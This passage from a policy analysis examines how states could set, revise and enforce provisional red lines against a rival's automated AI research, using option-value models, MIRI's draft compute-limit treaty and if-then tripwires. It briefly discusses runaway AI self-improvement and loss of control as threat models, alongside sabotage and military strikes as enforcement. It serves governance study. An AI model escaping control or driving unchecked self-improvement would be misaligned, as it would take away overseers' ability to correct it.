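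A company gains by loosening a rule that restricts it, but a deterring state might want to tighten a line that mainly restricts its rival, then loosen it once its own laboratories come close to crossing it. The state's revisions could therefore be biased in either direction.

The comparison is more useful for drafting thresholds, where the companies had the easier task. Anthropic could test its own models, read its own logs and ask its researchers how much Claude had helped them, yet it still could not say with confidence whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague. A foreign intelligence service would have to answer a similar question without that access.

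## Weighing an early error against a late one

A state watching a rival's laboratory will probably have to decide how to respond to a crossing of the red line before it knows whether the crossing is dangerous. It can respond to a crossing that may be harmless, or wait for better evidence that may come too late. Environmental economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, because a government that clears a forest often doesn't know what it is losing.

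### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, established that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If the government leaves the trees standing, it can still build the road later, but once it fells them, it can no longer act on what it learns about their value.

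OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives a similar example with numbers. A government can clear a forest for farming now, clear it later, or keep it. It knows what the farmland is worth but not what the forest is worth. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in all if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the odds are even, a government that commits today to keeping the forest forever can expect 190. One that waits to learn the forest's value before choosing can expect 230, because it will clear the forest only if that value is low. Clearing the forest today is therefore the best choice only if it brings in more than 230, but a conventional calculation, which ignores the option of waiting, would justify it at anything above 190.

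Economists call the gain from this kind of delay "quasi-option value". It depends on the decision-maker being able to learn something while waiting. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can get the missing information. For example, a government that waits for intelligence its spies cannot get has in effect decided never to act.

The result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices. Economists have disputed how widely it holds when the decision-maker can choose how much to commit, though Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice. A missile strike is close to all-or-nothing, while sabotage, which can vary in scale, is closer to the disputed case. People also seem to reason this way without the mathematics: Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence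 on the Irreversibility Effect*, report that their subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's result.

### Why irreversibility cuts both ways

A state can't take back an attack, which is a strong argument against enforcing a red line early as long as the state can still attack later if the evidence gets worse. But the rival's feedback loop may become impossible to stop in the meantime, and then the state can't reverse its decision to wait.

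Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case with both kinds of irreversibility. A government can spend an unrecoverable $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a long-lasting pollutant. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, that damage will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal odds. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favors acting now, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years and acting only if the damage rises to $30 would be worth $87 million more.

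This assumes that 2 percent of the pollution disappears each year. A fairly small change in that rate reverses the advice. If only 1 percent disappears, the harm lasts longer and is harder to undo, and acting now beats waiting by $162 million.

For a state trying to deter automated AI research, the equivalent of the $2 billion is an attack, which could lead to a war between nuclear powers, and the equivalent of the pollution is a runaway loop. We can't tell from theory alone which matters more. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that when a government might be unable to change course in either direction, that possibility can mean it should do either more or less early on.

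Pindyck also made the future damage less predictable, setting it at either nothing or $40 a ton, with the same average as before. Waiting then became more attractive by $506 million, because the government would have more to regret if it had paid to prevent damage that never came. This doesn't establish that great uncertainty about AI is a reason to wait. Pindyck's government can still end the emissions after ten years, whatever it learns, but a state that waits to see what a feedback loop does may learn that it is dangerous only when it can no longer stop it.

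Timing a red line is also harder if the damage turns catastrophic beyond some unknown point. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, takes this as a reason for earlier and stronger action but gives no formula for how much earlier.

### A model of the decision

A simple model can show what the choice depends on. Suppose a rival appears to have crossed a line, and the state can either enforce it now or wait for more evidence. Four quantities matter:

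- *p* is the chance that the crossing is dangerous.
- *L* is the loss if it is dangerous and nobody stops it in time.
- *E* is the cost of enforcing against a project that turns out to be harmless.
- *q* is the chance that, if the project is dangerous, waiting will reveal this in time.

Assume for now that enforcement always works. A state that enforces now pays *E* if the project was harmless, so its expected cost is (1−p)E. A state that waits pays *L* if the project was dangerous and the evidence came too late, so its expected cost is p(1−q)L. Waiting is therefore better when

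p(1−q)L < (1−p)E

Suppose the chance of danger, p, is 0.1, and L is set at 100 to fix the scale. If E is 10, waiting is better when q is above 0.1. If E is 2, waiting is better only when q is above 0.82. If E is 50, waiting is always better, because the average loss is 45 from enforcing and at most 10 from waiting.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has very reliable estimates of the four quantities, and even estimates of whether the loop would speed up or fade fall on both sides of the dividing value. Collingridge would have said that an official who knows this little should not calculate expected costs. But she can still use the model to find out what she would have to believe to justify waiting. If E is 2, she can ask her intelligence chiefs whether they expect to catch more than eight in ten dangerous projects in time. If they don't, she should not wait, provided she accepts the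 10 percent.

Most of E is probably the risk of war. If a war would be as bad as L, an E of 2 means a 2 percent chance that enforcing against a harmless project starts one, and an E of 10 means 10 percent. Delaney thought it about 60 percent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war if China disrupted its AI projects. The other 40 percent includes outcomes short of war, such as the United States carrying on in hardened sites, but the estimate gives no reason to think the risk of war is as low as 2 percent. E also depends on the means of enforcement. It might be 2 or less for quiet sabotage and 50 for a missile strike, so the same evidence could justify sabotage but not a strike.

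In the model, if E is 10 and q is 0.5, the expected loss is 9 from enforcing now, 10 from never enforcing and 5 from waiting. Waiting therefore has a quasi-option value of 4, the amount by which it reduces the loss compared with the better of the other two. If better intelligence raised q to 0.9, the expected loss from waiting would be only 1. A wrong guess about E can matter just as much, because at an E of 2 the expected loss from enforcing would be 1.8, while the loss from waiting would still be 5. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

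### When to stop waiting

The same inequality gives the chance of danger at which a state should stop waiting and enforce:

p = E / (E + (1−q)L)

With L at 100, this works out as follows.

| Cost of enforcing against a harmless project (E) | Waiting reveals 1 danger in 10 in time | Waiting reveals 5 in 10 | Waiting reveals 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% | 50% |
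| 50 | 36% | 50% | 83% |

If E is 10 and a state expects to catch nine in ten dangerous projects, it can wait to act until it thinks danger is as likely as not. If it expects to catch only one in ten, it should act once it thinks the chance of danger is 10 percent.

The chance of catching a danger in time, q, will change. If AI progress speeds up while the state's response time stays at five months, q falls, and the state should act on weaker evidence. The right moment to enforce can therefore arrive without new information about the rival's project. Officials would miss it if they watched only for a clearer sign of danger, so they also need to keep estimating how much time they would have after such a sign.

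Several of the model's simplifications affect the result. It assumes that waiting never produces a false alarm. If one harmless project in five eventually looked dangerous enough to attack, then at an E of 10 waiting would be better only if q were above 0.28, instead of 0.1. The model also assumes that enforcement against a truly dangerous project does no harm, although it could also start a war. If that harm is also 10, waiting is better at any q above zero. At an E of 2, this correction makes almost no difference.

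The model also assumes that nothing bad happens if the state leaves a harmless project alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that both an unrestrained race and deterrence raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and say they cannot determine which raises it more. If enforcing would end the race, E should be only the difference between the two risks. Suppose attacking a harmless project does 10 units of harm and letting the race continue does 8. The state should then use the row for an E of 2, where it has much less reason to wait.

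### When disruption only delays the rival

The assumption that enforcement works is the least realistic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would probably slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving elsewhere. Eventually developers might be able to go beyond today's frontier without large datacenters. Delaney counts disruption as successful if it delays the rival by at least six months.

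A delay reduces the expected loss only if something useful happens during it, such as an agreement, better safety methods, or the deterring state catching up. Let *d* be the share of the loss that disruption averts on average. Enforcing now then leaves an expected loss of p(1−d)L when the project is dangerous, and waiting leaves pL(1−qd). Waiting is better when

p(1−q)dL < (1−p)E

so the loss that counts is dL instead of L. If a delay averts half of it, waiting at an E of 10 is always better, and at an E of 2 it is better if q is above 0.64 instead of 0.82. If a delay averts less than 18 percent, waiting wins even at an E of 2, however poor the intelligence.

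A state that can only delay its rival has less reason to attack early, even though the delay would start sooner, because it would bear the full consequences of an attack for part of the benefit. Repeating the attack every six months does not improve this trade-off, since the state faces the same choice each time and the rival has learned from the last attack how to protect itself. More severe measures cause longer delays but do far more harm. Delaney thinks that a few nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years, by wrecking electronics and the power grid. It is hard to imagine an E that would justify this on a 10 percent chance of danger.

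The model leaves out the extra time that disruption gives the attacking state to study the project, so it understates the appeal of cheap, quiet sabotage. It also assumes that disruption would work equally well now and later. If disruption would stop the project completely today but avert only half the loss after the rival has hardened its datacenters, waiting would be better only with a q above 0.2 at an E of 10, and never at an E of 2. So a state that could only ever delay its rival should usually be slow to attack, while one that could stop it now but not later has reason to hurry.

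### Announcing a line and enforcing it

Everything so far concerns enforcement. A state can announce a line years before it has to decide whether to attack anyone. Enforcing the line risks a war. Announcing it can restrict the state's own laboratories, block useful work, and damage its credibility if a rival crosses the line and nothing happens. These are serious harms, but a government can withdraw an announcement, with some further harm, while an attack is irreversible. The argument for waiting therefore applies strongly to enforcement and only weakly to the announcement.

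Waiting to announce a red line also wastes most of the benefit, because a threat can prevent a crossing only if the rival knows about it beforehand, and a message takes time to spread through a large state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that key people on both sides have to believe in deterrence before it can work, and recall a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word".

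An announcement does make the later decision harder, though. Suppose that a state that has announced a line pays a cost *K* in lost credibility if it waits after a crossing. Waiting is then better only when

p(1−q)L + K < (1−p)E

With E at 10, a K of 3 raises the q needed to justify waiting from 0.1 to 0.4. If E is 2, waiting is never the better choice at that K, so even a state that is 90 percent sure a project is harmless would do better to sabotage it than to look weak. In this way, an early announcement can push a state toward an early attack, even though the two are separate decisions.

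Suppose E is 10, q is 0.5 and K is 3. Without an announcement, the state would wait, with an expected loss of 5. With one, it loses nothing if the rival stays below the line. If the rival crosses anyway, the state's best choice is still to wait, but its expected loss is now 8. Announcing is therefore still worthwhile if it has more than a 37.5 percent chance of keeping the rival below the line. If K were 1, a chance above one in six would be enough.

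These figures leave out the useful work that both sides would give up, and counting it would raise the required chance. But they show why K matters so much. A state that can explain in advance why it might let a particular crossing pass can reasonably announce a line it is unsure about, but a state that treats every crossing as a test of its resolve should announce only a line it expects the rival to respect. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff.

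### Whether delay multiplies costs and early action only adds them

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason to lean toward early action that doesn't require estimating p or q. Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, such as power grids, epidemics and financial markets, where small changes can set off large ones. Kolt and colleagues think that AI systems and their surroundings share features of these systems, including feedback loops. They say that where a risk is likely to spread swiftly and exponentially, the costs of delay are "often multiplicative", while those of early intervention are "often linear and additive".

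Their main comparison is with a pandemic. Closing borders works far better before a disease has spread widely, so the case for closing them can weaken as the evidence improves. They suggest that regulators act on interim results without waiting for a complete study, for example by tightening safety standards when early tests find signs of dangerous capabilities.

The claim about delay seems right if the feedback loop takes hold, but the loop might fade. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to risks that spread quickly, so an official still has to estimate the probability that this risk is one of them, which is p in the model.

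Whether the claim about early action holds depends on the action. Kolt and colleagues are discussing extra guardrails on an AI system, and a company that adds two guardrails probably pays about twice as much as for one. An attack on a rival's datacenter is different because its consequences depend on how the rival responds and how the attacker then responds to that.

Suppose an attack does one unit of damage, each reply does twice as much as the act before it, and every act has the same chance of drawing a reply. If that chance is 10 percent, the expected total is 1.25 units. If it is 40 percent, the total is 5 units. At 50 percent or more, the total grows without limit. A modest error about how likely the rival is to retaliate could therefore change the expected damage from an attack several-fold, just as a modest error about the doubling time changes the expected harm from delay.

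Escalation is a cascade of the kind Kolt and colleagues warn about, and the connections between systems that concern them make it worse. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a rival may see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended. Either error can therefore cascade, and complexity theory gives no general reason to prefer the early one when early action means an attack.

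The argument for early action is much stronger when the action harms no one. A state can train analysts, write reporting rules for its own laboratories, open talks with its rival and agree internally on what evidence would justify a response. The costs of these steps do mostly add up, and some would raise q, which makes it safer to wait before attacking. Announcing a line falls somewhere in between, because it does no damage by itself but a rival can react to it.

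### Whether an early line starts a race

Of the possible reactions to a red line, a race to cross it would do the most to defeat its purpose. By announcing a line, a state reveals which capability it considers decisive. A rival that had not taken automated research very seriously might start to, and might hurry to cross the line before the other state was ready to enforce it, as builders rush to get permits before a stricter code takes effect.

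Nobody appears to have tested this directly for AI. The closest argument comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who warn that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a state that races may convince its opponent that it has to race too, or that mutual restraint is impossible.

They illustrate the incentives with rough scores, and caution that only their order matters. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing alone scores no higher than mutual restraint because the winner might not dominate its rival and might lose control of its own AI. A state therefore gains nothing by racing if it expects its rival to hold back, but is better off racing if it expects its rival to race.

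A threat of sabotage lowers the score for racing. Even a small penalty makes restraint the better choice for a state that expects its rival to hold back, and a large enough penalty makes restraint better whatever the rival does. But announcing the threat also changes what each state expects of the other. If the announcing state exempts its own laboratories, its rival may reasonably see the announcement as part of the race.

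A rival's gain from rushing also depends on where the line is. If the line leaves the five-month margin of the earlier worked example, a rival that rushes across it is open to sabotage for those five months. If the line is at the danger level, there is no such period. Rushing therefore makes more sense against a late line than an early one, unless the rival doubts that anyone would enforce the early line. In that case, the rival risks little by crossing, and announcing the line only gives it a target.

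Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers released their models' weights. If they were right, an announcement could still have started a race at that time. If a race has begun since, an announcement could only speed it up, and the racing states would have more reason to want a limit that applies to both.

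## Forms a provisional threshold can take

Eguiluz and colleagues point out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. He accepted that people who decide early about a technology will often be wrong, and advised them to choose decisions whose errors can be noticed quickly and corrected cheaply. He also accepted that an arrangement that is easy to change usually costs more to run than a rigid one.

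A red line can follow this advice if it rests on a provisional threshold, which a state adopts now while stating that it will revise the threshold by a known procedure. This procedure, the revision rule, sets out who may change the threshold, when, on what evidence and in which direction. Strategists and AI researchers have suggested several forms the threshold could take, which differ a good deal in how soon an error would be noticed and how hard it would be to correct.

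### Several lines with growing responses

A state can limit the harm from errors by beginning with a mild response. It can draw several lines, respond to a crossing of the lowest with a request for information, and reserve disruption for the highest. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend something similar for sabotage, with interventions that grow more severe as a rival ignores them. MIRI, which is otherwise critical of MAIM, says gradual escalation gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the deterring state find out whether mild measures work before it tries harsher ones.

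Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete research projects that take a skilled person six months. Suppose also that the length of the projects it can complete doubles every four months, and that the state needs five months to disrupt a rival's work. The state could draw three lines.

| Projects AI can complete | Response | Time left before the danger level |
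|---|---|---|
| About 3 weeks | Ask the rival how far it has automated its research | 12 months |
| About 6 weeks | Demand inspections and threaten sanctions | 8 months |
| About 2.5 months | Begin disruption | 5 months |

If the three-week line turns out not to mark anything dangerous, the state will have asked an unnecessary question. It can move the line the next month without much embarrassment, because crossing it would not have led to an attack.

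The lower lines also show how fast AI is improving. At the expected pace, a rival would cross the six-week line four months after the three-week line. If it takes only two months, the doubling time has fallen to two months, and AI will reach the danger level in four more months instead of eight. The state needs five months, so it can respond in time only if it began preparing for disruption at the three-week line. If officials start work on each response only after the milder one has failed, the ladder could make them slower than a single line would.

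The rival may also refuse to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival that ignores demands for transparency and hardens its datacenters has given "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Hardening is fairly good evidence, but a refusal alone is not, because governments have ordinary reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from their most valuable companies. A state that treats every refusal as proof of belligerence will escalate without learning anything. But ignoring refusals may teach the rival to tolerate the milder steps of escalation, as the players in MIRI's tabletop exercises tolerated low-level sabotage.

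A ladder also needs more monitoring than a single line, because each line requires its own measurement. Outsiders can measure task length only on models they have access to, so the lower lines would probably have to rely on a mix of public test results and intelligence about what the rival's laboratories do in private.

### A cautious line on something countable

A state can avoid measuring a rival's research ability if it instead limits the resources that research needs. MIRI suggests drawing the line at advanced chip manufacturing, or at the concentration of computing power in large datacenters. Outsiders can find chip plants and large datacenters, which take years to build, so a response time of five months would be ample. Such a line would prevent development of the most advanced AI from starting, whereas MAIM tries to stop it partway. MIRI accepts that the line would delay some of the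 benefits of advanced AI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, turns this idea into a draft treaty between the United States and China that other countries could join. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold at which the 2023 US executive order required a report, and slightly less than developers used for some models near the frontier in 2025. Companies could keep running the larger models they already had, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Any run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

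The treaty also covers hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The two kinds of limit support each other, since a developer with 16 unmonitored chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They call their numerical limits guesses that need further study, and they set them low because they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

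The treaty has the most detailed revision rule of any of these proposals. An international Coalition Technical Body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to change them. If inaction posed a security risk, the body's director-general could change the computing limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. That council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto any change. Amendments to the treaty would need the agreement of both, and all members would meet every three years to review how it was working.

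Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty against short-term pressure to relax it. But they also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an unchanged limit would, after one year, allow models that would have needed three times as much computing when the limit was set. By the next review conference, the figure would be 27 times. The limit therefore loosens in effect if Washington and Beijing cannot agree to tighten it. Either government can also end an emergency tightening after thirty days by withholding its approval.

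The treaty would ban research that would make training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary, partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

Alternatively, the limit could fall threefold each year unless the two governments agreed to keep it where it was. A deadlock would then leave the real limit roughly unchanged. But a government whose companies needed less computing could refuse to hold the limit until it won concessions on something else.

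How well this form meets Collingridge's criteria depends on whether the limit is too low or too high. A limit that is too low is easy to correct, since developers can begin larger runs as soon as the two governments agree. But the error is hard to detect, because nobody would have trained the models that could reveal it. Scher and colleagues provide some ways to find out. Inspectors could see how models' abilities grow with computing between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and the technical body could allow larger runs for specific purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. If the limit is too high, the error may be easy to see but impossible to correct, because a dangerous model would already exist and someone might have published its weights.

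In one respect the treaty is less provisional than its revision rule suggests. Scher and colleagues would keep the ban even after governments had found out where the danger begins. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, and a globally monitored project to develop AI further. They want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. The treaty's numerical thresholds could change within a day, but the ban would continue until researchers had solved a different and possibly much harder problem.

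For automated AI research, the main difficulty is that a limit on training does not restrict how companies use the models they already have. A developer could comply with the limit while running thousands of copies of an existing model to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. They wanted to stop before that point, but by August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's in-house research, so a limit on training alone may no longer achieve this.

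The treaty bans research toward superintelligence and lets inspectors check what monitored chips are doing, but counting chips is much easier than telling whether a permitted model on a permitted chip is working on a better training method. A limit of 10^24 operations is also no longer early, since adopting it now would stop companies from training successors to models that people use every day. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for limits below the current level, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. However, those powers did not expect a new warship to do most of their scientific research, as a new AI model might.

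Enforcement in the draft resembles MAIM with written rules. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or a military strike. It would have to name its targets publicly and state what would make it stop, and the Executive Council would review whether the action was proportionate. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a measured action as a provocation. That promise would matter a great deal if governments kept it, because the main danger of acting on a false alarm is war.

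### Tripwires with conditional promises

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the if-then commitment, which sets out what a developer must do if a danger appears, without requiring anyone to agree on when it will. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes that the developer name a dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, and the safeguards it would require. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model.

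His main example is a model that could give a novice advice on chemical or biological weapons that would otherwise require an expert. A company that has made the promise may release such a model only if determined users reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. If it can't do both, it should not keep the model.

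Karnofsky thinks this kind of commitment appeals to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon get safeguards, while those who doubt it will ever come expect to pay for little more than testing. Governments might agree for similar reasons. Officials in Beijing who doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence could accept a promise they never expect to have to keep.

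Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six tripwires, one of which is the ability to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. He wants each to describe a plausible way of causing enormous damage, such as a realistic chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. He also wants tripwires only for dangers that are difficult to guard against, because companies can adopt cheap safeguards at once, without a tripwire. He describes his list as a sketch and expects people to revise it. He argues that companies waiting for thorough research could wait for years while AI advanced.

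The tests need revising even more than the tripwires do. Most tests are much easier than the task that would cause the harm. They are useful while models fail them, because a model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Once models pass, the results no longer show whether the danger is near. Karnofsky suggests planning a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that developers could build and run within a year or so. For weapons, it could be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making one. If a model passes, developers have no practical way to show that it is safe and should assume that it has the capability.

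Such a test is hard to design for automated AI research. The most convincing version would be to let a model use a laboratory's chips for several months without the researchers' involvement, then compare the successor it trained with the one the staff would have made. But this is close to what the red line is supposed to prevent. A much safer test could have AI systems improve a small model, as in METR's experiment, but the result, whether success or failure, may not carry over to the largest models.

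Since 2024, the companies that adopted promises like these have run into the problem Karnofsky expected, as Anthropic did when its models passed most of its quick biology tests. As a last resort, he proposed delaying a model until the safeguards were ready. Companies later qualified this part most heavily, because it does not bind their competitors.

A state that wants to deter a rival can't test the rival's models, so it may have more success checking safeguards than capability. Two governments could promise that no laboratory would let AI systems run research without certain safeguards, such as human approval of each new training run. Inspectors could then ask to see those safeguards at every large laboratory, however capable its models were. Some laboratories would spend money on safeguards they didn't need, but neither government would have to reveal how good its best model was.

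Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that tests trigger the safeguards when a model nears the tripwire. The company can resize the buffer without changing the promise. The margin in the earlier calculation serves the same purpose for a state, which could widen it whenever progress sped up.

### A deliberately vague line

A government can also leave the threshold unstated. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with an ambiguous red line and using detailed, continuing talks to clarify how each side would respond to specific developments. They point out that legislators often write words such as "reasonable" into statutes and people still adjust their behavior, while tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is particularly fragile.

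By Collingridge's standard, a vague line is the easiest form of threshold to correct, because nobody has to amend it formally. Officials who learn something new about automated research can explain it at the next meeting, and the meaning of the line shifts a little. Since the line contains no number, officials don't have to withdraw one that looks silly later, and a rival can't stop just short of one.

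Errors in a vaguely worded threshold are hard to find. Suppose that American and Chinese officials agree not to tolerate "uncontrolled" automated research. To the Americans, this might mean a laboratory with no human researchers left, while to the Chinese it might also include a laboratory whose staff approve the AI systems' experiments without understanding them. The two sides could meet for years without finding out that they disagree. If an American company then began approving experiments this way, Chinese hackers might sabotage it, and Washington would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

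The comparison with law omits the role of courts. "Reasonable" guides people's behavior partly because judges apply it to case after case and publish their decisions, which makes its meaning clearer. Governments would have to clarify the threshold's meaning through talks, and diplomats often have an incentive to leave disagreements unresolved so that they can announce progress.

If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja would let an early act of sabotage show the rival where the line is, but then the two sides would discover their misunderstanding in one of the most damaging ways possible. Their other example, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, also involves an event that both sides would recognize. Governments may argue about whether an attack that cuts power across a region was severe enough to justify a response, but they know that it happened. With automated research, they may also disagree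 about whether anything has happened.

Talks could expose such disagreements if they dealt with specific cases. Each government could privately mark a list of, say, 20 imagined situations as acceptable, worrying or intolerable, and the two could compare answers. One situation might be a company whose AI systems choose the experiments while people control the budget. The governments could keep their public line vague and repeat the exercise as the technology changed. They might not answer honestly, since each would like the other to believe that its tolerance was low. Even so, they could start by discussing the situations they had marked differently.

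### Reporting first and a line later

Several of the AI researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues would put off setting a threshold and begin with disclosure. Participant 25, a research scientist at a nonprofit, wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as things developed. Participant 11, who had left a frontier company, said, "We need governance that can adapt as capabilities evolve," and thought fixed red lines were too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Besides reports on how far companies had automated their research, participants most often suggested giving outsiders more information about models that companies use only internally.

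Mistakes in a reporting rule do little harm. If the rule requires the wrong figures, companies waste some staff time, and the government can request different ones in the next round. Reports would also supply some of the evidence that every other form lacks, such as the spending figures that governments need to estimate whether the feedback loop is speeding up.

A reporting rule does not stop anyone, though, and it leaves the line to be set later. A government that receives alarming reports still has to agree on a line, and by then a company about to cross it will have good reason to resist. Suppose agreement takes a year and the state then needs its usual five months to respond. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow 19-fold in those 17 months. If the danger began when AI could complete six-month projects, the government would have to start drafting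 when AI could complete projects of about ten days to be safe.

A government could shorten the delay in adopting a red line by drafting it alongside the reporting rule and leaving it unadopted. The rule would specify the reported figure that obliges the government to vote on the line. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about their treaty. They don't expect governments to accept it now, but they want measures ready for quick adoption when leaders decide to act.

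Reports to a company's own government do little to reassure a foreign one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty describes how the United States and China might build up to sharing information. They would first track chips at home and start research on verifying an agreement. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about the most important AI systems on their territory, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. Scher and colleagues set out the stages in more detail and would have the countries make these disclosures once a year, leaving out weights and algorithms. They offer the sequence as one possible path and don't recommend it.

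This order makes sense if there is time for it. A yearly disclosure would show each government what its rival could do some months earlier, and a laboratory might go from assisted to automated research entirely between two disclosures. A series of rising thresholds could partly make up for this, because governments could agree to hold their next meeting sooner after a particular disclosure or a refusal to disclose.

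### How often to review a threshold

Each of these forms depends on someone reviewing the threshold often enough. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones.

| Time between reviews | Growth if the doubling time is 7 months | Growth if it is 4 months | Growth if it is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
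| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 years | 35 | 512 | About 5,000 |

The three-year row shows why the conferences in MIRI's draft could not be the main way of updating it unless the ban on research had already greatly slowed progress. Scher and colleagues say the interval between conferences may need to be shorter, and they leave most changes to the technical body.

A review is useful only if it can move the line before a rival crosses it. Suppose that AI can now complete projects that take a skilled person half a month. The government believes that the danger begins when AI can complete six-month projects, and has set its line at 2.5-month projects to leave itself five months to respond. Two months from now, new research shows that the danger begins at three-month projects, so the line should be at projects of about 1.3 months.

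With quarterly reviews, the government moves the line a month after the research appears. AI reaches the new line of 1.3 months a little over five months from now, and the government still has its five months. With annual reviews, the line stays at 2.5 months, and AI crosses it after about nine months. By then AI is only one month from the danger level, and the government has had the right information for seven months without being able to use it.

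Quarterly reviews have drawbacks. If the two governments took six weeks to agree on each change, they would spend half of every quarter negotiating, and AI would improve by another 30 percent while they talked. Officials would have little time to find out whether the previous change was a good one, and frequent changes would make it harder for the rival to know where the line was.

An expiry date forces governments to decide whether to keep a threshold. If the threshold lapses after a year unless both governments renew it, neither is stuck with an early number that turns out to be foolish. But a government close to crossing the line can refuse to renew it and wait, and the threshold may disappear just as automated research is speeding up. An expiry date is therefore safer for a restriction that blocks useful work than for the line meant to prevent the worst outcome. The expiry may also never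 happen, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and which its members extended indefinitely in 1995.

Scheduled reviews keep the threshold in place while people argue about it. Because the dates are set in advance, holding a review does not signal that something has gone wrong. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members meet every five years and have adapted how they apply the treaty without amending its text. That pace was tolerable for nuclear weapons, but a fixed schedule does not adjust to how fast AI is changing.

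Reviews triggered by events can happen much faster. Triggers might include a model passing the hardest available test of AI research, a company withholding its best models from sale, or a sharp fall in the doubling time. The thirty-day emergency power in MIRI's draft works like this. However, someone has to notice the event and persuade the other side that it occurred, and a laboratory that knows which events trigger a review can try to avoid them. If an event is easy to dispute, arguments about whether to meet may use up the time the governments hoped to save.

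The governments could also hold a review each time AI improved by a set amount. If they met whenever the length of tasks AI can complete had grown by a factor of 1.7, they would meet about every three months at the present pace and every six weeks if progress were twice as fast. They would also need scheduled reviews in case the measure stopped working or companies stopped releasing the models it depended on.

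The governments also have to decide what happens if a review ends without agreement. For a capability threshold, the safest default is usually to keep the old one, because it continues to restrict the same capability. An unchanged compute limit becomes less restrictive over time, so the default there should be a lower limit. The default could matter more than the date of the review, since rivals are likely to disagree most when one of them is close to the threshold.

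## Keeping a revisable threshold credible between rivals

A review procedure is of little use if the rival stops believing the threat once the threshold moves. Suppose the United States announces that it will disrupt any project whose AI can complete 2.5-month research tasks. Its laboratories then find that the danger starts with longer tasks, and it moves the threshold to four months. If Chinese laboratories were approaching 2.5 months when the threshold moved, officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the Americans never intended to carry out the threat.

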